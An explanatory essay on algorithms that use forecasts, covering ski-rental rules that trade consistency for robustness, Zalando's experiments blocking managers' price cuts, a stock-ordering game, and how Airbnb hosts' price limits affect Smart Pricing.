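A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for b dollars, here $100, but doesn't know how long the season will last. A skier who knew the season's length would buy on the first day if it was at least 100 days and rent throughout if it was shorter, so the lowest possible cost for a season of x days is min(b, x). Companies face a similar choice between paying for cloud servers as they use them and reserving them for a year.

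Without a forecast, the skier can only pick a day M and buy at the start of that day if the season is still going. The cost is x if the season ends before day M, and M − 1 + b otherwise. If M is at most b, the worst season is one that ends on day M, right after the purchase. The skier then pays

1 + (b − 1)/M

times the lowest possible cost. If M is at least b, the worst seasons are those that reach day M, and the ratio is

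1 + (M − 1)/b.

The first ratio falls as M rises towards b, and the second rises as M increases beyond b, so the safest choice is to buy on day b. With b = 100, the skier pays at most $199 when $100 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.99.

### Clipping the buying day

Suppose software forecasts the length of the season. A skier who trusts it completely buys on day 1 if the forecast is 100 days or more, and otherwise never buys. This is the cheapest plan when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 60 days and the skier skis for 2,000, the skier pays $2,000 in rent instead of $100 for the skis, and a longer season would make the ratio worse.

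Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper, propose a more cautious rule. The skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1, buys on day λb if the forecast is b days or more, and buys on day b/λ if it is shorter, rounding up in both cases. This rule clips the recommended buying day to the range from λb to b/λ. It moves "buy now", which recommends day 1, to the start of the range, and "never buy", which recommends an infinitely late day, to the end. A skier who distrusts the forecast more picks a larger λ. With λ close to 1, the range shrinks to day b and the forecast hardly matters, while with λ close to 0, the skier follows the forecast almost completely.

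Two numbers describe such a rule, and lower is better for both. Its *consistency* is the highest ratio of its cost to the lowest possible cost when the forecast is right. Its *robustness* is the highest such ratio across all forecasts and seasons.

To find the consistency, suppose the software correctly forecasts a long season. The skier rents for almost λb days and then buys, paying at most λb + b, which is 1 + λ times the lowest cost. If it correctly forecasts a season shorter than b days, the season ends before day b/λ, so the skier only rents, which is the best choice. The consistency is therefore 1 + λ.

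The robustness follows from the two ratios above. Ignoring rounding, buying on day λb gives a ratio of at most 1 + (b − 1)/(λb), and buying on day b/λ gives a ratio of at most 1 + 1/λ − 1/b. Both are below 1 + 1/λ, and so is the ratio for every day in between.

With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is for a long season and on day 200 if it is for a short one. The table compares this rule with following the forecast completely and with ignoring it.

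| Forecast | Actual season | Lowest possible cost | Following the forecast | Clipping | Ignoring the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 300 days | $100 | $100 | $149 | $199 |
| Long | 50 days | $50 | $100 | $149 | $50 |
| Long | 30 days | $30 | $100 | $30 | $30 |
| Short | 50 days | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Short | 150 days | $100 | $150 | $150 | $199 |
| Short | 2,000 days | $100 | $2,000 | $299 | $199 |

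When the software correctly forecasts a long season, the ratio is 1.49. The worst ratios are 2.98, for the purchase on the last day of a 50-day season, and 2.99, for the long season that the software failed to forecast.

In the second row, clipping raises the cost from $100 to $149. The guarantee for the baker's range, that clipping never does harm, doesn't apply here for two reasons. In a 50-day season, the cost rises as the buying day moves from 1 to 50, then drops to $50 from day 51, so moving towards the best decision can increase it. In a long season, the best day to buy is day 1, which the range from 50 to 200 excludes. The skier's range instead guarantees a limit on the total cost.

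With a smaller λ, a correct forecast saves more and a wrong one costs more. At λ = 0.1, the consistency is 1.09 but the robustness is 10.99. In seasons that last at least b/λ days, a correct forecast saves (1 − λ)b compared with ignoring the forecast, while a wrong one costs an extra (1 − λ)b/λ. The skier therefore gains on average only if the forecasts are correct for more than 1/(1 + λ) of these seasons, which is 67% for λ = 0.5 and 91% for λ = 0.1.

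Small errors usually do less damage than the worst case suggests. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the forecast is wrong by η days, the ratio is at most

1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × lowest possible cost).

With λ = 0.5, a forecast of 95 days for a 105-day season therefore can't lead to a ratio above 1.7. The actual ratio is 1.05, because the skier rents throughout.

They also simulated seasons of 1 to 400 days, all equally likely, with b = 100 and λ = 0.5. Without a forecast, a skier can keep the average ratio to about 1.58 by drawing the buying day at random from a suitable distribution. The rule with forecasts did better until the standard deviation of the forecast errors exceeded 200 days. But part of its advantage comes simply from buying early, which usually saves money here because three-quarters of the seasons last more than 100 days. A skier who always bought on day 50, without any forecast,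 would have an average ratio of about 1.50, compared with 1.75 for always buying on day 100.

### Why no fixed rule improves both numbers

Suppose a rule guarantees a ratio of at most 1.49 when the forecast is right, and the software forecasts 300 days. If the season does last 300 days, the skier may spend at most $149. Renting throughout would cost $300, and buying on day t costs t + 99 dollars, so the skier has to buy by day 50.

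On day 50, the skier still can't tell whether the forecast is right. If the skier buys that day and the season ends that evening, the skier has paid $149 for a season that should have cost $50, a ratio of 2.98. Buying earlier makes the ratio worse, at about 3.5 for a skier who buys on day 40 of a 40-day season.

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, use this argument to prove that for large b, any fixed rule with a consistency of 1 + λ has a robustness of at least 1 + 1/λ. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) contains an exact version for any price. If a rule has a ratio of 1 + (k − 1)/b with correct advice, its ratio with wrong advice is at least 1 + (b − 1)/k, even if the advice is more detailed than a yes or no.

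Choosing the day at random improves the trade-off if the skier cares about the average cost. For large b, Kumar and colleagues' random version with a robustness of 3 has a consistency of about 1.22 instead of 1.5. Wei and Zhang prove that this is also the best possible.

### Tightening the range

The proof concerns long forecasts, and the skier has more freedom after a short one. Li, Christianson and Li (2025) point out in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that buying on day 100 instead of day 200 reduces the worst cost from $299 to $199 and costs no more if the short forecast is right. They also change the rule for forecasts slightly above 100 days. After a forecast of 120 days, for example, the skier plans to buy on day 121 and pays $120 in rent instead of $149 if the forecast is right. The worst cost is $220 for a season that should have cost $100.

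These improvements make near misses more expensive. If the season lasts 121 days instead of 120, the skier buys on the last day and pays $220, while the original rule would have cost $149. If the forecast is 95 days and the season lasts 105, buying on day 100 costs $199, while waiting until day 200 costs $105. The ratio of 1.99 also exceeds the limit of 1.7 that the original rule guarantees for an error of this size.

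Li and colleagues found that their rule did better than the original in simulations, but their forecasts were either exactly right or had errors with a standard deviation of 500 days, so near misses were rare. For a skier whose forecasts are usually off by a few days, the original wide range may be the better choice. Li and colleagues also tested a randomized version on records from a smartphone, where keeping an idle component awake is like renting and putting it to sleep is like buying. This version used the least energy relative to the optimum except when the forecasts were very good, when following them completely was better.

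### Forecasts given as probabilities

A single-number forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is. Suppose skis cost $3 to buy and $1 a day to rent, and the season has an 80% chance of lasting one day and a 20% chance of lasting five. The average is 1.8 days, so a skier who relies on the average would never buy, at an expected cost of $1.80. Buying on day 2 costs $1.60 on average, because a skier who reaches day 2 knows the season will last five days.

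This example comes from *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026). Its *Clamp Policy* finds the buying day with the lowest expected cost under the forecast probabilities, then clips it to the range from λb to b/λ. However wrong the probabilities are, the expected cost is at most 1 + 1/λ − 1/b times the expected lowest possible cost. For b = 100 and λ = 0.5, this factor is 2.99.

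Even when the probabilities are right, the clipped day may not be the best day in the range. Suppose skis cost $90, λ is 1/3, and the season is equally likely to last 60 or 180 days. The cheapest plan is to buy at once for $90. (Kim and Fan use this example in general form but overlook that plan.) The range starts on day 30, so clipping moves the purchase to that day, at a cost of $119. Buying on day 61, which is also in the range, would cost $105 on average. Since every day in the range has the same worst-case guarantee, the software should search for the best day within the range instead of clipping the best day overall.

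Kim and Fan follow this approach in their random rule, which minimizes expected cost subject to a limit on the worst case. They tested it with b = 50 and a robustness of 1.7 on seasons that had a 70% chance of lasting 30 days and a 30% chance of lasting 120. Its expected cost was 4% above that of the best plan, compared with 24% for an adapted version of Kumar and colleagues' random rule.

The Clamp Policy's guarantee is weak when the forecast probabilities are slightly wrong. Let η be the average number of days seasons would have to shift to turn the forecast distribution into the true one, and let θ be η divided by the expected lowest cost under the forecast. If the clipped day's ratio under the forecast is ρ, the true ratio is at most (ρ + bθ)/(1 − θ). With b = 100, ρ = 1.3 and an expected lowest cost of $80, this limit is 2.3 when η is 0.8 days. When η is 1.6 days, it is 3.4, which is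 worse than the guarantee for arbitrary errors.

Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, handle small errors by waiting. Their rule takes the best day according to the forecast and adds √b days, or 10 days for b = 100. If many seasons end just before the planned purchase, a forecast that is a day out would otherwise make the skier buy just as those seasons end. The rule also has a cap, √b days after the point where the forecast leaves at most a 1/√b chance of more skiing. Compared with the best plan for the true probabilities, the extra cost is at most a constant times

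min(√b × max(η, 1), b log b).

A second version also lets a person choose λ. This version's expected cost is at most (1 + λ) times the sum of the best plan's cost and B, where B is the extra cost above, and also at most 1 + 1/λ times the best plan's cost. As in the original rule, a larger λ gives the skier a firmer limit when forecasts are bad, in exchange for a weaker guarantee when they are good.

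### Forecasts with a known error rate

A forecaster is *calibrated* if seasons given a 90% chance of being long turn out to be long 90% of the time. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) uses a forecast probability v that the season will last more than b days. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the skier rents for b days before buying when v is at most 80%, and for b√((1 − v)/v) days when v is higher. For b = 100, that is 33 days when v is 90% and 10 days when it is 99%.

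The average ratio for seasons with forecast v is then at most

1 + min(v, 2√(v(1 − v))).

This is 1.6 at 90%, 1.2 at 99% and never more than 1.8. No fixed rule can guarantee a lower average for all distributions of seasons. If the probabilities may be off by up to α, the rule buys later, and the limit becomes

1 + 2α + min(v + α, 2√((v + α)(1 − v + α))).

This approach often had the lowest average cost ratio in a test on trips with New York's Citi Bike scheme, where buying a day pass corresponds to buying skis. The data are anonymous, so the test had to use single rides instead of a customer's whole day.

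The guarantee of 1.8 depends on calibrated forecasts, and bad data can ruin the calibration. Suppose falsified records skew the forecasts, so that only half of the seasons with a 90% forecast are long. The skier still buys after 33 days. The ratio is then 1.33 in the long seasons and can reach 4 in the short ones, so the average can be as high as 2.67, compared with 1.6 with calibrated forecasts.

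The rule's worst-case ratio is 1 + √((1 + α)/α) when α is below 1/3, and 2 otherwise. It grows without limit as α approaches zero, and is about 11 when α is 0.01. A cautious skier can reduce the worst case by entering a larger α than the measured one. Entering 0.1, for example, reduces it to 4.3. Shen and colleagues note that this raises the limit on the average cost, so α can serve the same purpose as λ.

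### What the guarantee relies on

The skier needs only the rent, the price and the range of allowed buying days to calculate the original rule's worst case. The forecast affects the cost only through the buying day, which the range limits. The limit of $299 for a season that should have cost $100 therefore holds even if somebody mistyped the lengths of past seasons, the model fits a straight line to a curve, or a ski shop tampers with the forecast to sell more skis. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar guarantees for problems such as data storage and scheduling, in a field also known as *algorithms with predictions*.

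An attacker can still make the worst case common by arranging a short forecast before every very long season. The skier then pays $299 each time, $100 more than if they ignored the software. A skier who suspects this should set λ to 1.

Better guarantees require assumptions that an attacker could break. In *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026), the skier has no forecast but receives a signal at a uniformly random moment of the season. A fixed rule can then keep the average ratio to about 1.478. But under that rule, when b = 100, a skier who receives the signal in roughly the first 10 days never buys. Anyone who could send an early signal in an endless season could therefore make the skier rent forever.

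The skier also needs to know the correct price of the skis. If the skier sets the range for $100 skis but they cost $200, buying on the last day of a 50-day season brings the total to $249, almost 5 times the $50 it would cost to rent every day. A fuel station's manager has a harder problem because the cost of a bad price depends on how customers respond, which the manager doesn't know.

In other problems, the worst-case guarantee depends on a human estimate. Li and colleagues also study a seller who sees one price at a time and must accept it or lose it. If every price lies between L and U, accepting the first price of at least √(LU) guarantees the seller at least √(L/U) of the highest price. This guarantee fails if the person who estimates L and U misjudges the range. The VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility that Li and colleagues use as a test case, rose from below 15 to over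 80 within a few weeks in early 2020. A seller who assumed a range from 10 to 40 could have accepted 20, expecting at least half of the highest price, and received less than a quarter of it.

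## Zalando's field experiments on managers' price cuts

A company can measure what its managers' limits are worth by removing them for some products and comparing profits. Zalando, which sells fashion online in 25 European countries, did something close to this in two large experiments, described in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). Three of the paper's four authors worked for the company.

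### How the software chooses a discount

Every product starts at full price. Later, software sets its discount in each country, from 0 to 70%, and recalculates it every week. A forecasting model predicts how many units would sell at each of 15 discount levels. An optimizer then picks the discounts that should bring in the most profit while meeting a revenue target.

The forecaster already contains one human rule. Kunz, Birr and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning based Forecasting*, built it so that predicted demand never falls as the discount rises. However, the predicted increase can still be far too large or too small.

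The increase is hard to predict because discounts aren't random. In *Price optimization at Zalando*, Gouttes (2024) points out that best-sellers never get large discounts, while products that sell badly get very large ones. The forecast for a best-seller at 50% off is therefore based on sales of products that few people wanted. Testing the forecaster on past data doesn't reveal the resulting error, because those data don't include heavily discounted best-sellers either.

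In *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (2023), Schultz, Stephan and colleagues measured how badly a forecaster of this type can do with unfamiliar discounts. In the training data, they replaced Cyber Week, when discounts are unusually deep, and the weeks on either side with ordinary weeks. The forecaster's error for Cyber Week 2022 and the week after rose from 54.7 to 80.0, on a scale where predicting no sales would score 100. For 2019, the error rose much less, from 57.3 to 63.2.

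### Limits inside the optimizer

Zalando therefore built limits into the optimizer, including a maximum discount and a maximum price change from one week to the next. Gouttes gives another example, a rule that the best products never get more than 10% off.

A weekly limit slows an error but doesn't stop it. If the discount can change by at most 10 percentage points a week, a bad forecast needs seven weeks to take a product from full price to 70% off, which gives somebody time to notice. A maximum discount limits how large the error can get, but without a weekly limit the discount can reach that maximum in a single week.

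Huelden and colleagues also mention "accidental over-optimization", in which an optimizer that compares 15 uncertain forecasts and picks the most profitable tends to pick one that is too high by chance. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026) describe a similar effect in a simulation in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*. With one of the two forecasters they tested, the optimizer's prices were forecast to earn 15% more short-term profit than prices based on perfect forecasts would have earned, but actually earned 7% less.

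Building the limit into the optimizer can produce a different discount from clipping its output. Suppose the maximum discount is 30%, and the predicted profit is €100 at full price, €80 at 20% off, €85 at 30% off and €105 at 40% off. Clipping would reduce the optimizer's choice of 40% to 30%, with a predicted profit of €85. An optimizer that searches only the permitted discounts would choose full price, with a predicted profit of €100. If predicted profit had a single peak, both methods would choose the same discount.

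The optimizer can also change other products' discounts when a limit binds on one of them, for example to keep revenue on target. The baker in the earlier example, who clipped the flour and left the yeast alone, could not do this. But the optimizer bases these adjustments on the same forecasts, so if the forecasts are wrong, the adjustments can be wrong too.

### Managers' price cuts as caps

After the software has set its discounts, category managers can propose deeper ones. Each manager handles part of the range, and an average product category, such as men's tall boots, contains about 39,000 products. Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall discount level suits the country's targets. In the period studied, these interventions set about 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of revenue and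 7% of profit.

Category managers could lower the software's price but never raise it. If the software recommends x and the manager wants m, customers pay min(x, m), so the manager's price works as a cap. This is an interpretation, since Huelden and colleagues call these decisions "human price interventions", not caps.

A manager's price at Zalando also differs from the baker's limit in two ways. The manager sees the software's price before picking which products to change, so a cap almost always binds when there is one. The manager also chooses the price they want to charge, whereas the baker chooses the largest order that could possibly make sense. The manager's price therefore has no safety margin and will often be below the best price.

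The comparison with a cap is still useful because Zalando, unlike a single fuel station, could estimate what its caps were worth by charging the managers' prices for some products and the software's prices for similar ones.

### Blocking the cuts expected to do worst

For the first experiment, Zalando chose interventions that seemed safe to block. It used its forecasts to compare the profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the software's price, and selected the half of the interventions where the manager's price looked worst relative to the software's. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries, or 124,923 combinations of product and country.

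The researchers grouped similar products within each country into 5,593 clusters and randomly chose half of them. For 15 days, Zalando blocked all of the managers' price cuts in the chosen clusters and applied them as usual in the others. Randomizing single products could have distorted the results. If one black boot gets a discount and a similar one doesn't, some customers will switch to the cheaper boot, which makes the discount look more effective than it is. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change their proposals.

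Blocking the cuts raised prices by about 36%. The paper gives this increase as 30%, measured as a change in the logarithm of the price. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%.

Raising a discounted price can increase profit while reducing revenue if the discounted price barely covers the cost. Suppose a jacket costs Zalando €38, and the shop sells 100 at the manager's price of €40 or 35 at the software's price of €54. The manager's price brings in €4,000 in revenue and €200 in profit, while the software's price brings in €1,890 in revenue and €560 in profit.

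The figure of 237% is so large partly because the products earned so little at the managers' prices. Huelden and colleagues also split the products by predicted margin. Blocking raised profit by 144% in the worse half and by 477% in the better half, but these percentages can mislead, because the gain in euros was 58% smaller in the better half. If the gain was €100 in the worse half, it was about €42 in the better one. The percentages then imply that the managers' prices produced a profit or loss of about €69 in the worse half and about €9 in the better half. One of these amounts was a profit and the other a loss.

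### Blocking every cut

The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, or around five million product-country combinations. For 13 days, Zalando blocked every intervention in the randomly chosen clusters. Managers had proposed and approved cuts for about 7% of the combinations.

Across the whole product range, blocking price cuts had no significant effect on profit (the estimate was a 3.6% fall), but most of these products had no price cut to block. The table shows the effects on products that did have one, with price changes given as ordinary percentages. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

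| Effect of blocking | First experiment | Second experiment, all cuts | Second experiment, better half | Second experiment, worse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +36% | +15% | +15% | +15% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −50% | −27% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −51% | −21% |
| Profit | +237% | −13%* | −32% | +11%* |

Blocking all the managers' cuts had an uncertain effect on profit. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%, so the cuts may have been quite valuable overall. For the better half of the cuts, blocking reduced profit by 32%, with an interval from about 11% to 54%, so the managers' prices for these products were better than the software's.

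The first experiment is comparable to the worse half of the second, since both consist of interventions that ranked below the median. Yet the estimated gain from blocking them was 237% in the first experiment and 11% in the worse half of the second. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the second estimate isn't significant because the sample was smaller. Sample size can't explain the whole difference between the estimates, because even the upper end of the second interval is only about 30%. The managers' price cuts were much deeper in the first experiment, and its starting profit was close to zero. The figure of 237% is therefore a poor guide to what another company would gain by blocking such cuts.

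Neither experiment shows what happened afterwards. Managers often cut prices because a product isn't selling and stock is building up. If a cut clears 100 coats in January, the shop may earn less that fortnight but avoid giving the coats away in April. But some of those coats might have sold at a higher price in February. Fashion retailers can't usually reorder stock during the season, so each sale now leaves one fewer item to sell later.

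### Why some cuts helped and others did harm

One likely cause of the harmful cuts is that category managers always propose the same discount for every country. Suppose a coat needs 40% off in Germany, where it has gone out of fashion, but would sell well in Finland at 10% off. A manager thinking about Germany cuts the price by 40% in both countries and loses margin in Finland, where the discount is 30 percentage points larger than necessary. In both experiments, discounts varied more between countries when Zalando blocked the managers' cuts. This fits the explanation but doesn't show how much of the lost profit the uniform discounts caused.

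Another possible cause is overconfidence, which would be consistent with the finance chiefs' narrow forecast ranges. In interviews, category managers said they sometimes distrusted the software because they couldn't see how it reached its prices. Distrust can be justified, though, and the experiments didn't measure whether managers were too sure of their own judgement.

The helpful cuts probably relied on information the software lacked. Category managers follow trends in one part of the fashion business, and a trend can change before the change shows up in sales figures. Most products sell nothing on most days, so the software may need weeks to detect a drop in demand that a manager notices at once. Gouttes adds that the data may not include a rival's aggressive advertising campaign or a football championship.

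The optimizer's limits may also have allowed managers to improve on its discounts. Suppose a pair of shoes is at 10% off and the forecaster correctly predicts that 50% would be most profitable, but the optimizer can raise the discount by only 10 points a week. It has to choose 20%, while a manager can go straight to 50% because the limits don't apply to overrides. Huelden and colleagues believe that this explains why the quality of interventions varied so much, but they don't report how often managers exceeded the limits or how profitable those cuts were.

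### Screening interventions by predicted margin

Huelden and colleagues propose that companies keep the promising interventions and block the rest. For each proposed cut, the forecaster predicts the profit margin at the manager's price and at the software's price, and the system rejects the cut if the margin is much lower at the manager's price. Zalando already has the forecasts, so this would take little extra work.

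The forecaster can predict a better result from the manager's price than from the optimizer's, even though the optimizer used the same forecasts, because the optimizer had to choose a price within its limits. In the shoe example, the manager wants 50% off, the forecaster also predicts a better result at that price, and only the weekly limit keeps the optimizer from choosing it. The screen would let the manager's cut through, so a price could break the limit only when a person proposed it and the forecaster predicted that it would do better.

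The experiments support this ranking under normal conditions, because they measured actual profits and higher-ranked cuts did better. But the gain from screening may be modest. The estimates from the second experiment imply that blocking only the worse half of the cuts would raise profit on products with interventions by about 5%. These products bring in 7% of Zalando's profit, so the company's total profit would rise by about a third of 1%.

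The screen has a serious weakness when the forecaster is wrong. Suppose a coat costs €30, the software recommends €60 and a manager proposes €45. Bad sales records lead the forecaster to predict far too many sales at full price.

| Price | Predicted sales | Predicted profit | Actual sales | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €60 (software) | 100 | €3,000 | 20 | €600 |
| €45 (manager) | 120 | €1,800 | 80 | €1,200 |

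The screen rejects the manager's price because that price appears to cost €1,200, although it would have doubled the profit. The more the forecaster overestimates sales at €60, the worse the manager's correct price looks. A fixed cap of €45 would still have worked, because it doesn't depend on the forecast. Screening therefore removes the protection that human-set bounds offer when a model is wrong.

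A company could screen prices with a different forecaster from the one used to set them. Schultz and colleagues built one that first predicts which discount a product would normally get, then estimates how demand responds when the actual discount is different. When they removed Cyber Week from its training data, its error for 2022 rose only from 60.0 to 61.5. It was less accurate than the usual forecaster in familiar conditions, but a screen must work for unfamiliar discounts. If both forecasters are trained on the same bad records, they may still make the same mistake.

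The company could also let through a small random sample of the cuts that the screen would reject. If these started to earn more than the software's prices, staff would know that the forecaster was no longer reliable. This would cost some profit while the forecaster was reliable, and staff would detect a fault only after enough sales.

### Giving managers one number to choose

Zalando has since changed what managers control during sales events such as Black Friday. In the system that Birr and colleagues describe, managers no longer need to adjust individual discounts. They choose a number α, and for each product the software picks the discount that maximizes

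long-term profit + α × revenue during the event.

A higher α leads to deeper discounts and more revenue now, but less profit later. Managers can compare the predicted results for several values of α before choosing one, and can still intervene by hand in a crisis such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

In 23 experiments across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024, the new system earned about 6% more profit than the old mixture of software and manual changes, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0%. Revenue didn't change significantly. The new system also used daily instead of weekly forecasts and a different objective, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the manual changes.

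Choosing α can't replace a cap. If the forecast for one pair of boots is badly wrong, a manager who adjusts α to offset the error also changes the discounts on other products.

### People who adjusted an algorithm's orders

People did better than an algorithm in an experiment on ordering stock. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants play a classroom game based on H&M's sales of swimwear, a blazer and trousers. In each period, players saw recent demand, the stock in hand and an algorithm's recommended order, then chose how much to order. They earned money on each sale and paid to store anything left over. Their score was their profit as a share of what they could have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over, with losses counted as zero.

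The algorithm estimates demand from the average of all past periods and assumes that every order will arrive on time. It also caps each order at average demand plus 1.64 standard deviations. If demand has averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 25, the cap is 141. Because the cap is calculated from past demand, if demand suddenly doubles to 200, the cap is too low until the new sales raise the average and the standard deviation.

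Each participant played up to three games, one for each product, with a different kind of help each time. The order was random, and the researchers recorded 187 completed games.

| Who chose the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model, after seeing the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's advice every four periods | 0.464 |
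| Person, after seeing both recommendations | 0.534 |

People who adjusted the algorithm's orders scored 24% higher than the algorithm alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They reacted faster to changes in demand and knew blazers sell better in autumn than in summer. The algorithm was much simpler than Zalando's and ignored the seasons, so people had more to correct.

A person who made every decision also did better than one who only gave the language model occasional advice. This could count against setting limits in advance, which also keeps people out of individual decisions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model had to interpret free-text advice, while clipping applies a limit exactly.

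Neither study deliberately introduced bad data, so neither measures how well people correct a rule fitted to corrupted records. The trousers game came closest, because a quarter of the orders never arrived but the algorithm kept counting them as on their way and ordered too little. In a similar case that the researchers ran without people, the algorithm counted 936 units as on their way and ordered nothing, although only about 390 could still arrive. Players in the trousers game often noticed the problem and ordered more than the language model recommended. A minimum order might have helped here, but a cap could not have, because the orders were already too small.

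Baek, Fu and colleagues also cite research by Fildes and others at four supply-chain companies, where small human adjustments to demand forecasts tended to make them less accurate and large ones to improve them. A company could therefore screen interventions by size, which would work even if its forecaster was faulty. But Zalando's first experiment is a reason for caution, because the managers' price cuts were large and reduced profit on average.

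## Rental hosts' price limits and what the algorithm can still learn

Zalando's managers saw the software's price before they cut it, but Airbnb hosts can set their limits in advance, as the baker does. With the Smart Pricing tool, the host chooses a minimum and a maximum nightly price, and software adjusts the price within that range as demand changes. The limits protect the host from bad prices, but they also affect what the software can learn, because it learns from the prices hosts charge.

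### A minimum, a maximum and some exceptions

Airbnb launched Smart Pricing in November 2015. A tool from earlier that year only suggested prices, which hosts had to enter by hand. An Airbnb product manager told Fortune (2015) that this was "more work than our hosts wanted to take on".

According to Airbnb's *What is Smart Pricing?* (2023), the software uses details of the listing and data on nearby searches and bookings, and hosts can switch it off for particular dates. Discounts can take the price below the host's minimum, so a host with a $100 minimum and a 20% weekly discount may get only $80 a night. Lizzie, then an Airbnb community manager, explained in *How Smart Pricing Works* that the maximum can be as high as $10,000. A maximum that high would never limit the price of most homes.

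A maximum that suits ordinary times can also be too high in an emergency. After the January 2025 wildfires, California's emergency rules limited price increases to 10%. Los Angeles is suing Airbnb, alleging that at least 2,600 listings were above this limit in early March, often because of Smart Pricing. Lane (2026) reports in *What Airbnb's LA Fires Price Gouging Lawsuit Means for STR Investors* that a judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2026. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't settle whether the allegations are true. According to Airbnb's help pages, the company may turn Smart Pricing off during disasters.

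Airbnb announced a new pricing tool in September 2026. Hosts again set a price range, but the tool also suggests one (Ellison, 2026, *Airbnb Fall 2026 Product Update*). A host who accepts the suggested range has little protection if the model is wrong, because the limits come from the same source as the price.

### Why the host may want a higher price

Accurate software can still recommend the wrong price for a host if it is designed for a goal other than the host's profit. Airbnb earns a percentage of what guests pay, while the host also has to clean the room and deal with the guests. Huang (2021), in *Tweaking the pricing algorithm*, compares renting a room for three nights a week at $150 with renting it for two nights at $200. The platform prefers the lower price because it brings in $450 rather than $400. The host makes more profit at the higher price if each night of hosting costs more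 than $50, including the value of the host's time and trouble.

*Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies* (Huang, 2021) estimated these costs from the pricing decisions of hosts in San Francisco, using data on more than 18,000 listings from 2015 to 2020. The median was $37 a night, and a quarter of listings had costs above $64. In the example, a host with the median cost would still earn slightly more at $150, while one with a cost of $64 would earn more at $200.

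If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the price that maximizes profit is half the cost of hosting above the price that maximizes revenue. A host with a cost of $64 therefore wants to charge $32 more every night. A minimum price can produce this increase only on the cheapest nights.

| Night | Best price for revenue | Best price for the host's profit | Price with a $92 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
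| Quiet | $60 | $92 | $92 |
| Ordinary | $150 | $182 | $150 |
| Busy | $240 | $272 | $240 |

A host can set a minimum price equal to the cost of hosting, here $64, without knowing anything about demand. Renting for less would lose money, so this minimum never excludes the most profitable price.

Huang simulated a design in which the platform decides how prices vary and the host sets their overall level. This design would also help on the other nights, and its results were close to the best possible for guests, hosts and the platform. When the platform instead controlled prices completely and maximized revenue, guests and the platform gained but most hosts lost. These results come from simulations, but Huang also cites an experiment by Filippas and others on a car-rental platform that took over pricing from car owners. Prices fell, revenue rose and many owners left the platform.

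*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) instead presents Airbnb's suggestions as an attempt to maximize each host's own objectives. Both descriptions of Airbnb's aim could be partly right, since software can be designed to maximize one listing's revenue without accounting for what the host's time is worth.

### Complaints about prices at the minimum

Many hosts complain that Smart Pricing keeps their price at or near the minimum. Hostfully (2026), a software vendor, writes that hosts "consistently report" this except on the most obvious peak dates. A host in Reno, replying to Lizzie's post, complained that the suggested prices for a four-bedroom house came to little more than $10 per person. In another forum post, *Smart pricing*, a host called Josephine7 reports a price below the minimum.

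None of this shows how often prices sit at the minimum, or whether higher prices would have earned more. Satisfied hosts have less reason to post, and some hosts choose high minimums. One host in Jamaica set the minimum at or just below the normal price and got bookings above it. If a host's normal price is in the middle of what good software would recommend, a minimum set at that price would override the software's recommendation on about half of all nights.

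Researchers outside Airbnb can't easily measure how often a host's minimum overrides the algorithm's price because they see only the final prices. *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform* (2025) has to infer who uses Smart Pricing, partly from daily price changes, which it found for 52% of hosts. Huang estimated that about 15% of San Francisco listings had fully flexible prices, but neither figure measures how often the minimum takes effect.

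### When the price stops varying

Suppose a company rents out 30 similar flats. At a nightly price of p dollars, guests book 30 − 0.1p of them on average, so each $10 increase reduces bookings by one. Revenue is highest at $150. Bookings vary randomly from night to night, with a standard deviation σ of 3.

The software estimates the effect of price by fitting a straight line to past prices and bookings. The variance of the estimated slope is

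σ² / (nV),

where n is the number of nights and V is the variance of the prices charged. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimation error, is the square root of this. Suppose the software recommends $100, $120 and $140 equally often, in random order. The table shows how a minimum affects what it can learn in 90 nights.

| Minimum | Prices charged | V | Standard error of the slope | Nights needed to match the first row |
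|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100, $120, $140 | 267 | 0.019 | 90 |
| $120 | $120, $120, $140 | 89 | 0.034 | 270 |
| $135 | $135, $135, $140 | 5.6 | 0.134 | 4,320 |
| $140 | $140 every night | 0 | No estimate possible | Never |

The true slope is −0.1. With a minimum price of $135, the standard error is larger than the slope, so the company could easily conclude that higher prices attract guests. It would need almost 12 years of data to learn as much as it could in 90 nights without a minimum.

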